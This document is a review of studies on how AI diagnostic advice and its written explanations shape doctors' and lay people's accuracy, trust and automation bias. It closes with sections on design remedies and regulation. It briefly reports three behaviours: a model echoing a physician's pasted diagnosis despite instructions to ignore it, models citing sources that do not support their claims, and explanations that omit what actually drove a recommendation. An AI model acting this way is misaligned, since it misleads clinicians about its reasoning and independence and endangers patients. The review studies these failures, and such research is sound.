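For both lay people and physicians, final accuracy was about the same whether or not the AI's advice came first, but a larger share deferred to the AI when it did. Among lay people, that share rose by 8.4 percentage points on average, although the rise was not significant after adjustments. Among physicians, the largest rise was 19 points, with written explanations. Columbia DBMI presents this as a weak point in physicians' resistance to bad advice.

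Each of the eight combinations of explanation and order had about 19 physicians, so a rise of 19 points represents three or four people. The rise also depends on the same flawed measure of deference. The result fits the common observation that people anchor on the first answer they see, but on its own it is weak evidence for how a hospital should arrange its software.

Asking doctors to answer first may also have a drawback, because doctors who have committed to an answer may resist good advice as well as bad. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy if they came before the physician had formed a hypothesis but did little if they came afterwards.

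### Chest X-rays and four kinds of explained advice

In *Fool Me Once?*, a chest X-ray experiment, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) measured the quality of every explanation as well as whether the AI's advice was right. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. For each X-ray, the AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant judged whether it was absent, possibly present or definitely present. The researchers set the AI's accuracy at 70%.

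Every participant read 80 X-rays, 20 with each of four kinds of help: the suggestion alone, or the suggestion with a heat map, a written explanation, or both. The researchers presented these as four different AI models, though one image classifier made all the suggestions. A small language model trained on radiology reports received each suggested finding and then wrote the explanation.

Three experienced radiologists rated how much of each explanation was factually correct. Kayser and colleagues then grouped the explanations by whether their rating was above or below the median and whether the advice was right.

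| Advice | Explanation | Name | What it may do to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Mostly correct | Convincing | Give her sound reasons to accept a right answer |
| Right | Mostly incorrect | Confusing | Make her doubt a right answer |
| Wrong | Mostly correct | Misleading | Make a wrong answer look well supported |
| Wrong | Mostly incorrect | Revealing | Expose the mistake |

The misleading combination is easy to produce, and it is more dangerous when the explanation is better. For the man with the torn aorta, an explanation that left out the arm readings could be true throughout and still support a diagnosis of heart attack.

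Averaged over all the X-rays, accuracy was similar with the four kinds of help. But when the AI was wrong, participants with only written explanations were 7.3 points less accurate than those with both text and a heat map, and 6.2 points less accurate than those with only a heat map. Misleading written explanations made participants 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than no explanation did. When explanations were confusing, participants with text were 6.6 points more accurate than those with heat maps, because the same tendency to agree led them to accept correct advice despite errors in the text.

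The written explanations therefore made people agree with the advice more, whether or not the explanations justified it. With heat maps, accuracy depended more on the quality of the explanation. A map that highlighted an irrelevant part of the chest could alert the reader to a wrong suggestion, but it could also make her doubt a correct one.

The combination of text and heat map did best in the convincing and revealing cases, where the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice. In those cases it scored 4.3 or 6.3 points higher than no explanation (the paper gives both figures). That benefit remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but some of the other effects did not. Kayser and colleagues chose their X-rays so that good and poor explanations were about equally common whatever the quality of the advice. Misleading and confusing explanations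 may be rarer in ordinary use, because wrong advice usually came with worse explanations.

The over-reliance was smaller than the term suggests. Participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when it gave a written explanation and 63.8% of the time on average otherwise. Both figures are below the AI's accuracy of 70%, so participants did not accept too much advice overall, but they accepted some incorrect advice and rejected some that was correct.

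Their opinions did not reliably reflect what helped them. They ranked the written explanations first and the heat maps last. They also judged the heat-map model to be 17% less accurate on average than the text model, although the two were equally accurate. They spent about 43 seconds per X-ray with the written explanations, compared with 36 with the suggestion alone.

### Medical students and the weight they gave to advice

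In the working draft *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues measured how much an explanation changes a person's beliefs. The 257 participants, Chinese medical students in their fourth to sixth years, each read 15 written cases with five possible diagnoses. For each case, they divided 100 percentage points among the diagnoses, saw the AI's advice, and divided the points again. The researchers paid them by a rule that rewarded reporting their probabilities honestly.

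ChatGPT-4o produced the advice, which was right 73.4% of the time. Half of the students saw only the recommendation, and the rest also saw reasons for it. The draft's example is a single sentence recommending a diagnosis because the patient has pain in the lower right abdomen, a high white cell count and another classic sign of appendicitis. It lists only findings that support the diagnosis, and the main text does not include the instructions used to generate it.

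According to the abstract, explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 when it was wrong. The draft's main table gives a gain of 6.3 and a loss of 4.9, and the discussion gives 6.0 and 4.4. The figures in the body of the draft produce the overall gain of about 3.2 points, while the abstract's would produce only 1.9. The direction of each effect is the same in all three places. "Accuracy" here means the probability that a student assigned to the right diagnosis, so a rise from 87% to 94% may mean that students who already had the right answer became more confident in it.

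| Average probability on the right diagnosis | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% |
| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% |

Wrong AI advice did the most harm to students who had initially been right. They first gave the right diagnosis a probability of 79.9%, which fell to 35.7% after wrong advice without an explanation and to 21.3% after wrong advice with one. Most of the harm therefore came from the recommendation itself, and the explanation added to it. When the AI was right and the student had been wrong, explanations raised the probability given to the right diagnosis from 74.6% to 88.4%.

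Khanna and colleagues then worked out how accurate each student must have taken the AI to be. Suppose a student gives appendicitis a 40% chance, and the AI recommends it. If she treats the AI as right 73% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the other four diagnoses, her new probability should be

(0.4 × 0.73) / (0.4 × 0.73 + 0.6 × 0.27/4) = 0.88

If she goes to 95% instead, she is treating the AI as right about 88% of the time. When the advice was right, students on average behaved as if the AI were 83.9% accurate without an explanation and 88.2% accurate with one. When it was wrong, the figures were 75.8% and 79.2%. Students gave unexplained advice too much weight, and an explanation raised the accuracy implied by their behavior by three or four percentage points whether the advice was right or wrong.

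Explanations also increased the students' confidence, slightly more when the AI was wrong than when it was right. Xu and colleagues found the opposite among physicians, whose confidence matched their accuracy better with a written explanation. The students may have lacked the knowledge to find reasons for doubt in the explanations.

Some students saw a single recommendation, and others saw probabilities for several diagnoses, such as 60%, 30% and 10%. Without an explanation, wrong advice did less harm when given as probabilities, with 18.2% of students reaching the right diagnosis compared with 10.4% after a single recommendation. When the probabilities came with an explanation, the share fell from 18.2% to 11.6%, a drop that was only weakly significant. If the effect is real, a hospital that shows doctors how often each diagnosis appeared in ten sampled answers might make them less cautious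 by adding a paragraph that argues for the most common one.

The draft also describes explanations as harmful to the most competent students. The quarter who had put the most probability on the right diagnoses beforehand gained 4.2 points from explanations of right advice and lost 10.0 from explanations of wrong advice. The table reports a net loss of 2.0 points for them, but when 73% of the advice is right, these figures give a net gain of about 0.4, which is almost no change. Explanations of wrong advice harmed these students more than the others because they had more right answers to lose.

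### How gains and losses net out

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations made people follow correct advice more often but did not improve their ability to distinguish it from wrong advice. Such explanations can still raise average accuracy, because following an AI more often usually helps if it is right more often than not.

Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *g* the gain from an explanation when the advice is right, and *l* the loss when it is wrong. The net effect is

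net = *a* × *g* − (1 − *a*) × *l*

and it is zero when *a* = *l* / (*g* + *l*). With equal gains and losses of five points, an explanation does nothing for average accuracy if the AI is right half the time, adds 2.5 points if it is right 75% of the time, and adds four if it is right 90% of the time. The table compares this with the effects that Khanna and colleagues list in their main table and with the difference between written explanations and bare predictions for the lay people in the experiment by Xu and colleagues.

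| AI accuracy | Equal: +5 and −5 | Students: +6.3 and −4.9 | Lay people: +4.8 and −6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −1.0 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| 50% | 0 | +0.7 | −0.9 |
| 60% | +1.0 | +1.8 | +0.3 |
| 75% | +2.5 | +3.5 | +2.0 |
| 90% | +4.0 | +5.2 | +3.7 |
| Breaks even at | 50% | 44% | 58% |

The AI in all five experiments was above these break-even points, and the best current models are far above them on exam questions. For three reasons, a hospital should be wary of concluding from this that explanations are safe.

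The gains from explanations will probably shrink as models improve. Students given right advice without an explanation assigned 87.4% to the right diagnosis, so an explanation could add at most 12.6 points. People who come to expect right answers may also accept them without an explanation.

A model's accuracy also varies from case to case. When Qwen3 gave the same answer in all eight samples on expert-level questions, about 79% of those answers were wrong. If an explanation raised a doctor's accuracy by five points when the answer was right and lowered it by five points when the answer was wrong, adding explanations to these answers would lower the doctor's accuracy by 2.9 points overall. Doctors are likely to read explanations most carefully on hard cases like these.

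The sum also gives every diagnosis equal weight. If losing a right diagnosis harms patients three times as much as gaining one helps them, equal effects balance out only when the AI is right 75% of the time. If it harms them nine times as much, the AI must be right 90% of the time. Missing an aortic dissection could easily be that much worse than the average mistake.

Khanna and colleagues propose showing explanations only when the AI is confident. In their simulation, explaining only the 45% of cases that passed a confidence threshold raised the overall gain from 3.2 to 3.8 points. The AI was right in 91% of those cases. They did not test this on people. The threshold would also do little about repeated errors, which would tend to pass it and reach the doctor with an explanation.

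### What could reconcile the results

The experiments differ in so many ways that no single factor can explain the pattern. The last column of the table gives the overall effect of a written explanation compared with advice alone.

| Participants | Task | Answered before seeing the AI | Overall effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists (Spitzer and colleagues) | Name the disease | No | +7.2 points, partly from better advice |
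| Lay people (Xu and colleagues) | Melanoma or mole | Half of them | +2.9 points, could be chance |
| Primary care physicians (Xu and colleagues) | Name up to three diseases | Half of them | −8.1 points, could be chance |
| Doctors and students (Kayser and colleagues) | Judge one suggested finding | No | No significant difference |
| Medical students (Khanna and colleagues) | Weigh five diagnoses | All of them | About +3 points |

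Expertise is the most plausible factor. Specialists working in their own field did well with explanations, and *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* is another example. Its 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless lesions) of 79.9% with plain AI predictions and 82.7% with explained ones. Individually, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change. Skill at the particular task seems to be what matters, and a medical degree does not guarantee it. The primary care physicians could name few of the skin diseases without help, so they had little knowledge to check an explanation against.

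The task affects what an experiment can detect. When there are only two possible answers, anyone who rejects wrong advice is automatically right, so changes in reliance show up directly in accuracy. But a participant who has to name the disease herself can reject wrong advice and still give a wrong diagnosis. This difference between tasks probably explains part of the contrast between the lay people and the physicians.

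Format also matters, though the clearest evidence concerns the ranked list. Radiologists made errors by following a ranked list far more often than by following a single diagnosis, whether short or long. The written explanations also differed. The radiologists read about 190 words that went through the patient's findings, while the medical students read a short list of supporting reasons. The longer text gives specialists more to check, but Spitzer and colleagues' results do not show that the radiologists used it to find mistakes.

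The AI's accuracy ranged from 65% to 83% in these experiments, which explains why the overall effects tended to be positive or close to zero, but it cannot explain why lay people did so much worse when the AI was wrong, because the AI they used was the most accurate. Perhaps people find an AI's errors harder to resist when it is usually right, but none of the five experiments tested this by varying the AI's accuracy.

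Whether participants answered before seeing the advice does not explain the differences either. The medical students all gave their own probabilities first, and explanations still moved them away from correct answers. The radiologists saw the advice from the start and rejected about 70% of the wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning. Answering first may protect doctors who have good reasons for their answers, but it did not give the students such reasons.

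## Trust, wrong advice and the design of explanations

In most of these experiments, written explanations made people more likely to follow the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Doctors surveyed by a hospital would therefore probably say they trusted the AI more when it explained its advice. That extra trust is an improvement only if they had been rejecting too much good advice, and it makes matters worse if they had been accepting too much bad advice. The hospital could not tell which was the case from a rise in the trust score.

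### How studies measure trust, confidence and reliance

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies of people working with AI in healthcare and found 57 that explicitly measured trust. Of these, 41 used questionnaires or other self-reports, 19 used interviews and similar methods, and 17 observed behaviour, such as how often clinicians overrode the AI. Only six checked whether trust matched the AI's performance. Trust, confidence or willingness to use the system increased in 28 of the 57 studies, but the reviewers warn against taking such increases as evidence of appropriate reliance.

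Questions about trust measure what the clinician thinks of the system or its recommendation, while questions about confidence measure how sure she is of her own answer. Confidence can change even when the answer doesn't. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents who had read a mammogram sometimes kept their reading after seeing the AI's output but became more or less confident in that reading, mostly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. A study that counted only changed readings would miss this effect, which matters because a resident who feels surer may be less likely to ask a colleague.

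Reliance shows up in what people do. One common measure, the weight of advice, compares how far someone moved with how far the advice would have taken her:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advised estimate − first estimate)

Suppose a doctor estimates a 20% chance of aortic dissection, the AI estimates 80%, and she settles on 50%. Her weight of advice is 0.5, because she moved 30 of the 60 percentage points toward the AI's estimate. That is too low if the patient has a dissection and too high if he does not, so researchers measuring appropriate reliance must also know whether the AI's advice was right.

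In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) measured both trust and reliance. They gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 short written cases, each with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model. Ten recommendations were right and 11 were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each one, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it, how transparent they found it and how likely they were to act on it. The trust score was the average of these three ratings. Participants learned whether the recommendation was right only after they had rated it.

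Participants trusted wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than right ones, yet they accepted half of the wrong ones (374 of 748) and rejected about one in six of the right ones. In one of the two sets of cases, the first wrong recommendation came after four right ones. Average trust fell from 5.4 to 3.6 at that point, but 16 of the 34 participants still accepted the recommendation.

Part of the mismatch may arise because people rate trust on a scale but must either accept or reject a recommendation. If a nurse accepts everything she rates above 4, her rating can fall from 6 to 5 without changing her decision. The averages also cannot show whether the people who doubted a recommendation also accepted it.

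The participants decided correctly 66% of the time, counting both accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice as correct. Accepting everything would have given 48%, the share of recommendations that were right. With a model that is right 90% of the time, the same acceptance rates would give 80%, while accepting everything would give 90%. The same acceptance rates can therefore be good or bad for patients depending on the model, and the trust score does not show which.

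The study was a small pilot with a paid online panel whose members reported their own professions. When participants ran out of time, the researchers counted each missing decision as a rejection. Leaving out those 50 decisions raises the share of wrong advice accepted to 52% and lowers the share of right advice rejected to 13%.

### Wrong advice and trained physicians

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether wrong advice from a language model still misleads physicians trained to evaluate such advice critically. In 2025 they recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of this training, which also covered what language models can do and how to prompt them. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside ordinary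 reference materials. Half, chosen at random, received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Three physicians scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group had written each answer.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
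|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis right | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, including the three with sound advice. If the errors lowered scores only in the other three, reasoning scores in those cases fell by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on physicians who read a wrong recommendation was probably larger.

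The comparison group saw correct advice, so the 14-point difference combines any benefit from correct advice with any harm from flawed advice. The trial does not compare flawed advice with no AI. If these physicians would have scored 73% without AI, the flawed advice left them no worse off on average. The trial also does not isolate the effect of explanations, because both groups could read the same kind of recommendation. Sánchez adds that the trial had no untrained group, so it shows that training did not prevent the effect in these physicians, but it cannot show whether training reduced it.

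### Earlier evidence from systems that read images

Radiologists had shown the same weakness with a different kind of AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each image. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave it credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

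| Radiologists' experience | Ratings correct when the suggestion was right | Ratings correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong. Like the trial by Qazi and colleagues, the study compared right with wrong advice and had no unaided group. Sánchez also points out that the researchers simulated the AI and made its errors far more frequent than those of systems in clinical use. The drop in accuracy is good evidence that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but it can't be used to estimate the size of the effect in a screening clinic.

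Experts resisted wrong advice better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, which compared nine readers' performance with and without AI. The readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the arteries of the brain. On scans where the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers saw nothing suspicious in 19 of 30 readings without AI but in only seven of 30 with it. For very experienced readers, the count was 19 of 30 both times. The study is small, with 30 readings per group, but it fits the view that people resist wrong advice best when they can do the task well themselves.

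Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. They asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing a patient's breathing failure. Each clinician assessed two cases without AI, then six with it. For three of those six, the researchers used a deliberately biased model. One such model rated pneumonia as very likely in any patient aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

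| | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change in accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to the clinicians' unaided accuracy of 73.0%, so this experiment does measure harm compared with working alone. The heat maps should have exposed the bias. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Yet they recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points of accuracy lost, with a 95% interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 better. This result does not rule out useful protection, but it gives little reason to expect it. In Jabbour's view, a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it implies about the model. A doctor who sees a highlighted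 rib may not conclude that the model is guessing the patient's age.

Kayser and colleagues found heat maps more useful than text when the AI was wrong, but heat maps do not reliably improve accuracy beyond the AI's prediction alone, even when that prediction helps. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's predictions and 88.5% with predictions and heat maps, but the last increase could be due to chance.

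An explanation can't help when the AI fails to flag anything, because the reader sees only an unmarked image and has no wrong statement to question. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers found 71% of certain cancers on their own, but only 39% when they worked with an AI that had missed those cancers. The test included unusually many AI errors, so the drop may be smaller in practice.

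### Longer explanations, sources and visible contradictions

Two experiments give clearer evidence about the text of an explanation, but they tested members of the public, not clinicians. Clinicians may know enough to judge an explanation's content and care less about its form.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 American adults, recruited online, to read questions with a language model's explanations of its answers and estimate the chance that each answer was right. Some questions were trivia, and others came from academic and professional exams, including medical ones. Participants overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations.

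In the second part of the study, 179 of the participants read explanations in three lengths and three degrees of certainty. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra text did not make the answers more accurate. This is a problem because models write at length by default. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that models do this because developers tune them to human ratings, and people tend to rate longer answers higher.

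Shortening explanations saves reading time and may reduce lay readers' unjustified confidence. The case for shortening them for specialists is weaker. The radiologists studied by Spitzer and colleagues did better with about 190 words than with about 60, though partly because the longer texts came with better diagnoses. In Kayser and colleagues' experiment, written explanations added about seven seconds per X-ray, so cutting text that is already short would save little time. A reasonable compromise would be to cut sentences that contain no finding or claim the doctor can check.

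Kim, Vaughan and colleagues studied sources and contradictions as well as explanations. Their 308 participants answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers prepared Theta's responses in advance with ChatGPT and Perplexity so they could vary whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with clickable sources.

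Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on wrong ones. A hospital wants both of these effects, which rarely occurred together in these experiments. Explanations and sources both made participants more confident and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, so a survey of confidence would not have shown that only sources reduced reliance on wrong answers.

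In the chest-pain case, the explanation dismisses the difference between the patient's arms as common in older people. A link to a guideline on aortic dissection would let the doctor learn that the difference is a warning sign. But checking takes time, and people may not bother. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues cite an earlier study of AI-assisted search in which participants rarely clicked on source links. If checking a source takes a minute, checking one claim for each of 20 patients takes 20 minutes. Hospitals can reduce that time by linking to the exact passage, but they must also check that the passage supports the claim, since models sometimes cite sources that do not.

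Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and participants relied on those answers less than on wrong answers with no explanation. The contradictions arose naturally, so those three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. Still, the result suggests that if a model's explanations become more consistent but its answers do not become more accurate, its errors could become harder to notice.

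Voting can hide a similar clue, because an explanation taken from the winning side doesn't show that other samples disagreed. The system could also show the vote count and the best argument for the second most common answer, which would add a few lines to read. If the samples repeat the same error, there might be no second answer to show.

### Asking the doctor to answer first

A doctor who records her own diagnosis before seeing the AI's can compare the two. Xu and colleagues found that more people deferred to the AI when they saw its answer first, although their evidence for physicians was weak. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested both orders with 70 American physicians and a customised version of GPT-4.

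Physicians who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI's analysis. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. The difference between 82% and 85% could be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (95% interval 1.1 to 16).

This seems to count against asking doctors for their own answer first, but the trial did not separately test cases where the AI's advice was wrong, which is when that answer should help most. The researchers did not plant errors, and the AI alone averaged 87%, so deferring to it usually worked.

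Answering first took 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers left out six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds, or about 15%. For a doctor who uses the system for 20 patients a day, the extra 92 seconds per case would add up to about half an hour.

The order can also affect the AI's answers. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the model sometimes shifted its answer towards theirs despite instructions to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, its list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them and 3% when it had not. Such agreement would look like a second opinion, although the model would partly be repeating the physician's own answer. A hospital could avoid this by storing the physician's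 answer and sending the model only the case.

### Showing uncertainty and the case against a diagnosis

Steyvers and colleagues made a model's explanations more informative without changing its answers. They matched phrases such as "I am not sure" to the probability that the model had assigned to its answer. People's estimates of the model's accuracy were then closer to the truth, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

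Qazi and colleagues tested a stronger warning in a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). Seventy-two AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The system averaged the ratings from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these warnings scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

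This is the most direct evidence that a design change can protect physicians from a language model's mistakes. Physicians can read a traffic light at a glance, but the hospital must run three more models for every recommendation. The benefit may be smaller in practice for two reasons. First, half of the recommendations were wrong, so a warning that only made physicians warier of all advice would have helped, whereas with a very accurate model it could do harm. Second, the researchers inserted the errors themselves, so there was no particular reason for the rating models to make the same ones. Wind and colleagues found that large models from different developers often share real errors, so a traffic light based on such models might well be green for a wrong answer.

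Faithfully reporting one model's uncertainty has the same weakness, because it would reassure the doctor when the model repeats an error across samples. When the samples disagree, the hospital can go beyond reporting uncertainty and withhold the model's answer.

A contrasting explanation gives the model's reasons for choosing one diagnosis over another. An argument for a heart attack over an aortic dissection would have to cover the blood pressure in the two arms, which an ordinary explanation could leave out. The doctor would have to read two arguments instead of one.

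The evidence for this approach is still thin. The review of imaging methods describes an experiment in which 118 people saw either heat maps or counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to differ for the AI to change its answer. The counterfactuals scored higher for understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants were not experts, and the scores measure opinions, which can become more favorable even if decisions don't improve.

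The system in the trial by Everett and colleagues contrasted its diagnoses with the physician's by displaying them side by side, with the evidence for and against each. Everett and colleagues credit this design for the improvement in scores, because an earlier trial with the same cases found no benefit from ordinary GPT-4. However, the two trials recruited different physicians, and 32% of those in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one. Isolating the effect of the contrast would require a trial that randomly assigned physicians to receive either the comparison or a plain explanation.

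### Whether a generated explanation can meet the rules

American law exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the clinician can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when deciding on a diagnosis or treatment. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026, but the condition is part of the law. Software that analyses medical images cannot use the exemption.

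Whether a generated explanation meets this condition depends on what "basis" means. If it means the medical grounds for the recommendation, an explanation that cites the patient's findings and links to current guidelines gives the doctor something to review. She also needs the record, in case the explanation leaves something out, and time to read it, which she may not have in an emergency such as a torn aorta.

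Linzmayer and Elhadad showed that a generated explanation can leave out the statement that influenced the model's recommendation. Such explanations are therefore a poor choice for the "basis" of a recommendation, if "basis" means what produced it.

The European Union's AI Act classes most medical devices that use AI as high-risk. It requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions that state the system's accuracy and limitations. It also requires human oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output. According to Sánchez, a July 2026 amendment postponed these duties for most AI medical devices by a year, to August 2028. Separate rules on telling people when they are dealing with AI have applied since August 2026.

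A generated explanation can help a doctor interpret one recommendation, but it does not show how often the system is wrong about patients like hers. It may also work against the oversight duty, because explanations often make people more likely to accept wrong advice. Tested accuracy figures, checkable sources and a record of disagreement between the model's sampled answers would serve these duties better, together with software that makes recommendations as easy to reject as to accept.

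Sánchez objects that a hospital can satisfy a requirement for human oversight on paper by having a doctor countersign recommendations she has not examined. He suggests tracking how often doctors override the system, but acknowledges that the rate is hard to interpret, since a rate near zero may mean that they accept everything uncritically or that the system is nearly always right. He also recommends that doctors record a reason for accepting or rejecting a recommendation other than that the system produced it. These records could matter in court, since the body that handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor.

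Before putting a system into use, a hospital could also directly test how well its doctors oversee it. It could give them past cases with known answers, mix in some wrong recommendations, and count how many right and wrong recommendations they accept with and without the explanation.
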